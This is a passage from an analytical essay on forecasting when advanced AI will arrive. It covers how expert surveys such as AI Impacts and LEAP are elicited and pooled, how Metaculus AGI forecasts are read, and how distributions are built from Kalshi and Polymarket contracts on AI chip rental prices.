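The authors also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to do virtually all cognitive work better than top experts would arrive before 2028. One reader of the AI Futures Project had put Kokotajlo's August figure at 23% by the end of 2027. Since the authors all gave at least a 35% chance before 2028, their 10% quantiles must also fall before 2028, which is no more than 14 months from the date of the forecast. As a milestone approaches, the early side of the interval shrinks, while the late side can still extend for decades.

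Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought much of the evidence had been public for months, so forecasters should have updated earlier and in smaller steps.

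### How much of the early tail is an assumption?

Critics of these models object that the choice of curve determines the earliest dates, and that the data cover too short a period to show which curve is right. The main example is the AI Futures Project's argument that growth in time horizons has to accelerate because the horizons must eventually become infinite.

In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo defended this argument with a toy model in which an AI improves steadily but its horizon grows faster and faster. Suppose an AI starts a task 10 points ahead of a human but then gains one point an hour less than the human does. The human catches up after 10 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If later systems narrow the hourly shortfall to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 points, the horizon grows to about 13, 20 and 40 hours. When the shortfall reaches zero, the human never catches up,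 so the horizon is infinite.

The reader with a physics background replied that extra time brings diminishing returns for both humans and AI until both stop improving. He compared horizons to chess, where programs passed humans long ago and have kept improving at about the same rate without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo accepted that straight lines were an oversimplification but said that curves that flatten gave the same qualitative result. This makes acceleration plausible at some point, but the early tail depends on when acceleration becomes strong enough to matter, which the argument doesn't establish.

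The AI Futures Project's stronger response was to rely less on time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of the one year of work that Kokotajlo requires. At his doubling time of 4 months, those doublings would take 43 months if growth is steady, but 16 months less if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The simple uplift model has only 4.2 doublings left, so the same acceleration shortens the wait by only 3 months, from 21 to 18.

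The same problem arises after coding is automated, when the forecast depends on how quickly AI will improve at research. Kokotajlo's median for the rate at which research taste improves was 3.0, and Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's increases the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Uplift estimates also come largely from staff surveys, where a steady bias would matter less than a growing one. Naam's objection to benchmark trends also applies here. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the "AI 2027" scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. If he is right, the whole distribution should move later, whatever shape the curve has.

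### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that no single model or expert should determine the range. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and anyone who publishes a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably and all had a long tail of late dates. Ord thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable choice for a forecaster.

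Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. One reader objected that such milestones are vague and might occur years apart. Ord replied that precise definitions also cause problems. A forecast of when AI can do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, and the forecaster would still have to work out how that date relates to the dangers. But because the milestones are vague, part of his 97-year interval may reflect doubt about what would count as arrival.

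A broad range can also make a forecaster slow to learn from new evidence. Ord's argument is strongest when experts have seen the same evidence and still disagree. METR saw internal data at Anthropic that most forecasters had not, so an opinion formed before its report deserves less weight unless the forecaster has since considered the findings. A forecaster could accept this and still keep a long tail of late dates. Mowshowitz, who has read the report, advises against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally against any plan that fails if superintelligence comes later.

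## How are experts' intervals elicited and combined?

Mixing several experts' distributions, as Ord suggests, requires a distribution from each expert. Few people can produce a full probability curve on request, so researchers ask each expert for two or three points, fill in the rest of the curve with a formula, and then merge the curves. Filling in and merging the curves can each add skew that no expert expressed or remove skew that most experts did express.

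### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can fix a year and ask how likely an event is by then, or fix a probability and ask for the year. Someone with consistent beliefs would name points on the same curve either way. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, puts one form to half of its respondents and the other form to the rest. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed its 2023 survey. These are the median answers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

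| Probability reached | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who had to name a year | 5 years | – | 20 years | 50 years |
| Respondents who had to name a probability | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | – |

At both points where the rows can be compared, the predicted wait was twice as long under one form of the question as under the other. For some milestones, the two groups' answers barely overlap. Researchers asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

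The wording of the milestone mattered even more. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, which sounds similar to every task. The published median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Some of the 69-year gap may come from differences in the instructions and the preceding questions. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation version came after questions about particular jobs. Adamczewski treats the two as framings of one question and merges them. He worries that readers will otherwise pick the date they like. Of the seven papers he found that quoted a result, six gave only the task date and one gave both.

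### From three answers to a curve

The respondents gave three numbers each. To merge people who answered different questions, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a lopsided curve for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. If $k$ sets its shape and $\theta$ its scale, the probability of arrival within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

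where $\Gamma(k)$ makes the total equal one. The fit chooses $k$ and $\theta$ to minimise the sum of squared gaps between the probabilities a person stated and those on the curve.

A gamma curve fits the median task answers of 5, 20 and 50 years well. With $k=1.5$ and $\theta=16.9$, it gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. The median answers for occupations were 40, 70 and 100 years, which are symmetric. Gamma curves always have a longer tail on the late side, so the fit adds some skew that the answers don't have. With $k=9$ and a median of 70 years, for example, the 10% and 90% quantiles are 44 and 105 years.

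A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three, and Adamczewski found that the fit was sometimes poor at one end of the range. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%, yet the squared-error rule counted this as a miss of only 0.1. Adamczewski prefers either a logarithmic penalty, which treats errors near 0% and 100% as serious, or curves that pass through all three points. Neither change moved the combined result much, because most of the individual fits were acceptable. The choice of curve matters more when estimating one expert's tail than when averaging hundreds of experts.

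### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The choice of average greatly affects the combined result. Suppose four experts give bell-curve forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. Three expect an event in 10 years, and the fourth expects it in 30.

A linear pool averages their probabilities at each date. If $F_i$ is expert $i$'s probability of arrival by then, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one,

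$$F(t)=\sum_i w_i F_i(t).$$

Quantile averaging takes the date at which each expert reaches a given probability $p$, and averages the dates:

$$Q(p)=\sum_i w_i Q_i(p).$$

The median of the pool is 10.9 years. The fourth expert gives almost no chance to the first 20 years, so the average reaches 50% when the other three reach 66.7%, which is 0.43 standard deviations after year 10. The average reaches 10% when those three reach 13.3%, at 7.8 years. By year 20 they have reached 100%, and the average stays at 75% until the fourth expert's probability starts to rise. It reaches 90% when the fourth expert reaches 60%, at 30.5 years. Quantile averaging is simpler here because all four curves have the same shape, so the combined curve has that shape too, centred on year 15, the average of 10, 10, 10 and 30.

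| Method | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.8 years | 10.9 years | 30.5 years |
| Quantile averaging | 12.4 years | 15 years | 17.6 years |
| Median of the four curves | 7.4 years | 10 years | 12.6 years |

None of the experts' own forecasts is skewed, but the pool is heavily skewed late because it keeps their disagreement as a second hump around year 30. Quantile averaging instead turns the disagreement into a shift of the centre, which removes the skew, though it would keep a late skew if every expert's own forecast had one. The median, which Adamczewski favours for surveys, gives no weight to the fourth expert's forecast.

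The pool is the better choice when experts have different theories and one of them is probably right. If three of the experts think existing methods will be enough and the fourth thinks AI needs an invention that will take decades, the truth is unlikely to lie in between. Quantile averaging would then put 80% of the probability between 12.4 and 17.6 years, a range to which no expert gives more than about 11%. Quantile averaging makes more sense when the experts share a theory and differ because each has misjudged the same quantity a little, as when several people estimate a doubling time from the same noisy chart. Their errors partly cancel, and the centre of the group is more reliable than any member. The gap in this example is ten standard deviations, which is hard to explain as noise, so I expect most readers to prefer the pool.

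However, pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one, as Ranjan and Gneiting proved in work cited by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The pooled forecast is typically too wide because it adds disagreement between forecasters to individual ranges that were already wide enough. When individual ranges are too narrow, as Chatfield warned they usually are, the extra width may help.

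### What the choice did to the AI Impacts results

AI Impacts used a linear pool. Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how far the upper end depends on that:

| Result from the 2023 survey | 20% quantile | Median | 80% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.) The year 2843 arises because a sizeable minority of respondents gave full automation of occupations almost no chance even by 2500, a date by which most of the others thought it nearly certain. It is not anyone's considered view of the labour market. If a fifth of a panel stays near zero, the average cannot go much above 80%, however sure everyone else is.

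Merging the questions and taking medians reverses the skew on a log scale. The last row, counted from 2023, is 25, 50 and 80 years. Its median is twice its lower end, and its upper end is 1.6 times its median. For occupations alone, the pool's upper end was 9 times its median. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it largely because taking the median of probabilities at each date gives the same curve as taking the median of dates at each probability.

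He couldn't have used ordinary quantile averaging because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for when the automation of all occupations becomes 50% likely was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to confident forecasts. With forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is 3.2%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric one falls to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric average zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

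### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Readers of a one-off survey with vague milestones can't judge which respondents to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people every month about outcomes with written rules for deciding what happened. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

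People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. Among the experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute reweights the answers so that the panel resembles the invitation list in these and several other respects. It reports that this hardly changes the results, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

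For a quantity such as a benchmark score, LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Its headline figures are medians of the answers, so "the median expert gives a 25% chance of 9% or less" means that 9% was the middle answer for the 25% quantile. The institute also fits a distribution to each expert's quantiles and combines them in a linear pool. Here are three of its questions, with all figures in percent:

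| Share forecast | Median answers for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles | Middle half of experts' medians | Pooled quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9, 18, 28 | 9 to 30 | 7.3 to 34.6 |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 8, 20, 35 | 10 to 40 | 6.9 to 46.2 |
| US sales of newly approved drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 10, 25, 43 | 10 to 50 | 8.4 to 53.8 |

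The first column roughly measures how unsure an individual expert is. The second measures how much experts disagree about the central value, so its range would be narrow if they all gave the same median, however unsure each was. Only the pooled range includes both kinds of uncertainty, so it is the one to compare with the interval from a simulation.

The variance of the pool splits neatly in two:

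$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{average of the experts' variances}}_{\text{own uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of the experts' means}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

In the example with four experts, the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts contributes 4 to the total variance, and disagreement among them contributes 75, or 95% of the total. LEAP's experts are much less certain of their own forecasts. This uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance for assisted work hours in 2030 and 49% across all questions of this type, and disagreement accounts for the rest. An interval based only on the spread of these experts' medians would leave out about half of the variance.

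LEAP doesn't ask experts for their 10th and 90th percentiles, so an 80% interval has to come from a curve fitted to their answers, and those answers don't settle which curve is right. For work hours, the quartiles are 9%, 18% and 28%. A normal curve that roughly fits them has a 90th percentile of 36%, while a lognormal curve that roughly fits them has one of 53%.

AI Impacts' charts contained another kind of range, a 95% bootstrap interval around the average curve. It shows how much the average would move with a different sample of researchers, and it is narrow when samples are large. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so he prefers to show the middle half. With tasks and occupations merged, that half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048.

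### Measuring asymmetry person by person

A pool can be skewed because experts see a risk on one side or because a few of them disagree with the rest. To separate the two, an analyst can measure the skew of each person's answers first and average afterwards. For someone who gives a low quantile $L$, a median $M$ and a high quantile $H$, a simple measure is

$$A=\frac{(H-M)-(M-L)}{H-L}.$$

$A$ is zero for a symmetric interval and approaches 1 when nearly all of the range lies above the median. The four experts' intervals above each have an $A$ of zero, but their linear pool, with quantiles of 7.8, 10.9 and 30.5, has an $A$ of 0.73.

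If a survey asks for probabilities instead, the analyst can take the probability each person gives to an outcome above their own central forecast and subtract the probability they give to an outcome below it. For a two-piece normal centred on its mode, the difference is $(\sigma_2-\sigma_1)/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$, or 0.2 with the spreads of 0.8 and 1.2 from the fan-chart example. The average difference across a panel measures the balance of opinion about risk, and disagreement over the central forecast can't distort it.

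LEAP's published medians allow a rough version of the test. For self-driving trips, the median answers of 8, 20 and 35 give an $A$ of 0.11, while the pool has a median of 19.2 and an $A$ of 0.37. For drug sales, $A$ is 0.09 for the median answers and 0.37 for the pool. Most of the pools' skew therefore seems to come from disagreement between forecasters, though a set of median answers may not match any one person's interval. In log-odds, the median answers skew slightly downward, with an $A$ of about −0.15 for both questions, and the pools are close to symmetric.

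The AI Impacts answers on tasks show a similar pattern. Waits of 5, 20 and 50 years skew late when measured in years, but they skew early on a log scale, because the median is 4 times the lower end and the upper end is only 2.5 times the median. The linear pool's waits of 8, 24 and 87 years have ratios of 3 and 3.6, so they skew late even on a log scale. That late skew comes at least partly from averaging people who disagree.

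### Time horizons and the year of AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. These group medians are close together, but they don't measure how uncertain the members of each group were.

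The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives one forecaster's range for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of about 15 and an 80% quantile of about 40. The median is 1.6 times the 20% quantile, and the 80% quantile is 1.7 times the median, so the range is almost symmetric on a log scale. The forecaster accounted for the possibility of faster growth by raising the median, with almost no added skew.

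LEAP also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.2 doublings, within about eight months, but they allowed three to four years for the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours. They may have expected an abrupt slowdown, but it seems at least as likely that they thought differently when asked for a date than when asked for a level, as happened in the AI Impacts survey. Superforecasters were more consistent, with a median of 2028 for eight hours.

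The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms very good professionals at most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's quartiles for the date are 2039, 2050 and 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. Multiplying the quartile probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057 and an 80% interval has no upper end this century. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date ignores the chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 and puts the median about seven years too early.

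### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, say each scenario best matched reality. The average expert forecast 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which the institute initially reported as the probabilities of those scenarios.

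Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the survey's answer options as well as its reporting. Even in the slow scenario, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents could not choose anything slower, and Bouchard feared that this would pull them towards faster forecasts. To show that wording can greatly affect answers, Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

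Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied below Bouchard's post that the instructions asked for the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Murphy said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that other LEAP questions cover the full range of outcomes. He regarded the extinction result as a problem with measuring tiny probabilities, and so less relevant to ordinary questions. He agreed that the report should have kept the words "best matching".

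The best-match rule logically handles the missing option, but the list of options may still have influenced the answers. Testing this would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question that includes a slower scenario. Murphy said LEAP was running tests of framing, but until one covers this question, the 28% for slow progress is hard to interpret.

Bouchard later raised the more damaging objection that a forecast share of panellists is not a probability, just as a forecast that 55% of voters will choose a candidate is not a 55% chance that the candidate wins. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. An expert could therefore give almost exactly the published average while believing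 that the probability of rapid progress is less than half that figure.

Murphy defended the design because it lets the institute reward accuracy. The panel's votes can be counted in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively settle how fast progress was. That justifies asking the question, but not calling the answer a probability. In December 2025 the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

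### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Experts can disagree about economic questions because they expect AI to have different capabilities or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. The median expert in LEAP predicted that the number of white-collar jobs in the US would grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of experts gave central forecasts from −4% to 5%. An economist who predicts −4% may expect very capable AI soon, or may think that modest AI is enough to replace office workers.

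Asking for forecasts under each scenario separates the two, and Murphy and colleagues planned to do this for employment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economists both expect 6% growth in jobs without rapid AI progress:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Job growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 10% | −10% | 4.4% |
| Economist B | 40% | −20% | −4.4% |

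A's and B's forecasts are 8.8 points apart. If A adopted B's probability of rapid AI progress but kept her own view of its effects, her forecast would fall to −0.4%. That would close 4.8 points of the gap, and the other 4.0 would come from disagreement about effects. If she adopted B's view of the effects first, her forecast would fall only to 3.4%, leaving 7.8 points due to disagreement about AI progress. The order matters because a more harmful effect lowers the forecast more when rapid progress is more likely. Averaging the two orders attributes 6.3 points to AI progress and 2.5 to its effects.

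The split shows which evidence could narrow the range. New measurements of AI systems can bring A and B closer on the 6.3 points within a year or two. The other 2.5 points will probably remain until rapid progress has happened and someone can count the jobs.

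## What distributions can be read from prediction markets and forecasting platforms?

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets accept new forecasts at any time, while expert panels answer when a researcher sends them a survey. Metaculus, a public forecasting website where users don't bet money, combines their probabilities and scores each user once the outcome is known. Users can also enter a whole distribution for a date or a number. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. Each price gives only one probability, so an analyst has to build the distribution from several contracts.

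### How Metaculus collects a distribution

Metaculus's general FAQ explains that users draw their forecast by adding together up to five logistic distributions, each with its own weight. A logistic distribution resembles a bell curve with thicker tails. If its centre is $m$ and its scale is $s$, the quantile for probability $p$ is

$$x_p=m+s\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The quartiles therefore lie $s\ln 3$ from the centre, and the 10% and 90% quantiles lie twice as far away, at $s\ln 9$. Metaculus displays only the median and quartiles, but for a forecast with a single component, a reader can get an 80% interval by doubling the distance from the median to each quartile.

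The doubling applies on the question's axis, which may be logarithmic. Notes on Metaculus's data format at skills.cat list a minimum, a maximum, the type of bounds and, for log scales, a "zero point". Suppose a question about time horizons has a log axis with its zero point at 0 hours. If a user sets a median of 24 hours and an upper quartile of 48 with one component, the lower quartile is 12 hours and the 80% interval runs from 6 to 96. On a linear axis, the same two numbers would put the lower quartile at zero and the 10% quantile at minus 24 hours, which is impossible. Whoever chooses the axis therefore influences the skew of every simple forecast on the question.

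A question's bounds can be closed or open. Users can't put any probability beyond a closed bound. They can put some beyond an open one, but only as a single total, so the forecast doesn't show how that probability is distributed. For example, the range for Metaculus's main question about AGI ends in December 2199, and any probability beyond that date covers both arrival in 2250 and no arrival at all.

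Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability density that a user gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that this rule is proper, meaning that users get the best average score by stating what they believe. However, Metaculus adds a uniform layer to every forecast, at 1% of the density of a completely flat forecast. This prevents extreme penalties, but it also means that users gain almost nothing by distinguishing a very unlikely outcome from a nearly impossible one. If the outcome falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the user placed beyond that end of the range.

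The incentives are weaker still for AGI. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. The main AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If AGI arrives in November 2030, users will have earned scores for about 10 of the question's 179 years, so even a perfect forecast would get less than 6% of the score it could earn on a question that ran its full length.

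Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts when it combines them, but a forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. The general FAQ calls the result a weighted median, and in one place mentions "a weighted aggregate" as an alternative. The choice affects the width of the range, because averaging the users' curves would include their disagreement, as a linear pool does, while a median would leave much of it out. More elaborate weighting seems to help little. For questions that resolved in 2021, a method that weighted and calibrated each user had an average squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. Metaculus retired that method in November 2024.

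### The two AGI questions

Metaculus has questions on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. To count as general, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose it, and meet several other criteria. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on such thresholds have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

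The table shows the forecasts on Metaculus in late October 2026 and in earlier snapshots. Two of these come from the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) and two from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The October 2025 figures appeared on the page for the second question, which Anthony (2020) wrote. Longterm Wiki saved the March 2026 figure. The undated snapshots are ordered by number of forecasters.

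| Milestone and snapshot | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, undated | 1,437 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
| General AI, undated | 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1.7% |
| General AI, October 2025 | 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | – |
| General AI, March 2026 | 1,800 | – | September 2032 | – | – |
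| General AI, October 2026 | 1,900 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | – |
| Weakly general AI, undated | 1,523 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 | 2.0% |
| Weakly general AI, undated | 1,554 | September 2025 | December 2026 | October 2029 | 1.0% |
| Weakly general AI, October 2026 | 1,800 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | – |

The medians have moved both earlier and later. The forecast for general AI reached 2030, moved later to 2033, and then returned to 2030.

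Between October 2025 and October 2026, the distance between its quartiles fell from almost 17 years to less than nine. Most of this narrowing came from the event moving closer rather than from growing confidence. Measured as waits from the date of each snapshot, the quartiles were 2.9 and 19.6 years in 2025, a ratio of 6.7, and 1.4 and 10 years in 2026, a ratio of 7, so the forecast's relative uncertainty barely changed. Most of its skew toward later dates also disappears on a log scale. In 2026 the median wait was 2.9 times the lower quartile, and the upper quartile was 2.5 times the median.

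If the logistic shape holds on that scale, doubling the distances from the median to the quartiles gives an 80% interval from about April 2027 to 2051. A normal curve through the same quartiles would put the upper end in 2049. The shape matters much more at the 99% quantile, which is about 180 years away with the logistic curve and 90 with the normal curve.

The lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, had already passed when Metaculus displayed it in late October. Some users may believe that an existing system meets the criteria and that Metaculus will eventually resolve the question to a past date, which its rules allow. Others may not have updated their forecasts. A reader who is sure that the event hasn't happened should discard the quarter of the probability that falls before the lower quartile and rescale the rest. The new median is then the old 62.5%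 quantile. If the probability is spread evenly between the old median and upper quartile, the new median falls around October 2028, about a year later than the old one.

### From threshold contracts to a distribution

A threshold contract pays a fixed sum if a number ends at or above a stated level. Suppose a market offers five such contracts on the hourly price of renting an AI chip, with invented prices of 0.92, 0.70, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.09 for at least $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8. The difference between neighbouring prices is the probability that the rental price lands between the two thresholds:

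| Rental price | Calculation | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $4 | 1 − 0.92 | 8% | 8% |
| $4 to $5 | 0.92 − 0.70 | 22% | 30% |
| $5 to $6 | 0.70 − 0.38 | 32% | 62% |
| $6 to $7 | 0.38 − 0.18 | 20% | 82% |
| $7 to $8 | 0.18 − 0.09 | 9% | 91% |
| $8 or more | 0.09 | 9% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% between $5 and $6. Reaching 50% takes 20 of the 32 percentage points in that range, so the median is 5 + 20/32, or about $5.63. The same calculation gives a 10% quantile of $4.09 and a 90% quantile of $7.89. The 80% interval extends $1.53 below the median and $2.26 above it, but it is almost symmetric on a log scale.

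Each step contains an assumption. Treating prices as probabilities assumes that traders don't value a dollar more in some outcomes than in others, which can also fail for option prices. Subtracting prices assumes that they all reflect the same information, but if the $7 contract last traded a week ago and the $8 contract traded today, the difference can even be negative. Placing the quantiles assumes that probability is spread evenly between thresholds. This matters little in the middle of the distribution, since spreading probability evenly on a log scale instead lowers the median by only about 2 cents.

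The contracts don't show how the top 9% of probability is distributed above $8. The same prices fit a mean of about $5.77 for the whole distribution if those outcomes average $8.50, or $6.36 if they average $15. Both figures use midpoints for the other ranges and $3.50 for the lowest. A small price change could also make the upper end of the 80% interval impossible to read from the contracts. If the $8 contract rose from 9 cents to 11, the 90% quantile would lie at an unknown point above $8.

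In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) applied the subtraction method to economic contracts. In July 2025, for example, a contract for a US interest rate above 4% in December cost 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference gave an 18% chance of exactly 4.25%, since the central bank moves in quarter-point steps. When a contract had not traded that day, they used its last price. They built each distribution outwards from its most likely value and did not let the cumulative probability fall, so that old prices in the tails would not distort the centre. They preferred trade prices to the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, because the gap between those offers was sometimes large for unlikely outcomes.

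About 150 days before an interest rate decision, Kalshi's average error was similar to that of professional forecasters, and on the day before, its median and mode had been right every time. Interest rate markets are much more active than the ones for AI.

### The AI contracts that trade

The best-documented AI contracts are on the price of renting chips. In late May 2026, Semafor reported that Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance that Nvidia's B200 chip would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday. That left a 60% chance of a lower price, so the median was below $5.91, but one contract can't show how far below. 许 reported in *另类数据拉响警报*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the price peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and had fallen to $4.22 by 21 June.

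That episode also shows why an analyst should not mix contracts with different payout rules. A contract that paid if the price reached $6 at any time that quarter would have paid out, while one that depended on the price on 21 June would not. A set of "ever reached" contracts gives the distribution of the highest price, which lies above the distribution of the final price. Other contracts settle on an average, such as one on whether the H200 chip's hourly price would average more than $5 over August. A "yes" cost 30 cents on 6 August. Averages usually vary less than single-day prices, so their range should be narrower.

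Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market for AI’s most precious resource*, gives figures from the research firm Allium for the size of these markets:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | 5 | 3 |
| Total traded by late July 2026 | $4.4 million | $285,000 |
| Open positions | 517,000 contracts | 130,000 shares, backed by $125,000 |

By comparison, Diercks and colleagues found a volume of nearly 100 million for a single interest-rate decision. Kalshi also lists contracts on spending by large AI users such as Google and Meta. Exchange-traded futures on computing power would probably attract more money, but Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's version was still awaiting approval in August.

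Most of the chip contracts that these reports describe settle within days or weeks. Kalshi combines its contracts into forward curves, which estimate prices up to a year ahead. Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Extends Its Exchange Model to GPU Pricing* lists curves for the B200, H200 and A100 chips. Analysts at the broker Bernstein took a price of $5.41 from the B200 curve, according to *Kripto türevleri yapay zeka hesaplama gücü piyasasına erken girdi*, a Turkish news report. They described trading as largely speculative and still at an early stage. A forward curve gives only one price for each date, so anyone who wants a range needs the prices of the underlying contracts.

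Allium found that two days before a contract closed, its price typically implied a value about 10% away from the final one, and concluded that the contracts weren't ready for serious hedging. But rental price volatility may explain much of that error. The B200's rental price fell 31% in 22 days. If daily changes are independent, typical moves grow with the square root of time, so if a move that large were typical over 22 days, a typical two-day move would be about 11%. Even contract prices that reflected all the available information would then miss by roughly as much as Allium found. June was probably an unusually volatile month, so thin trading may still explain part of the error.

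The data behind the contracts are also incomplete. Kalshi uses prices from the data firm Ornn, and Polymarket users rely on its competitor Silicon Data. Semafor notes that neither firm can see the private contracts between the biggest companies. Both rely on spot prices from smaller cloud providers, which tend to be more volatile, so the resulting range is probably too wide for the price a large AI company pays. The range alone is also a poor guide to how much computing power AI developers will use, because rents can rise from either strong demand or a shortage of chips.

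### Why long-dated prices are weak

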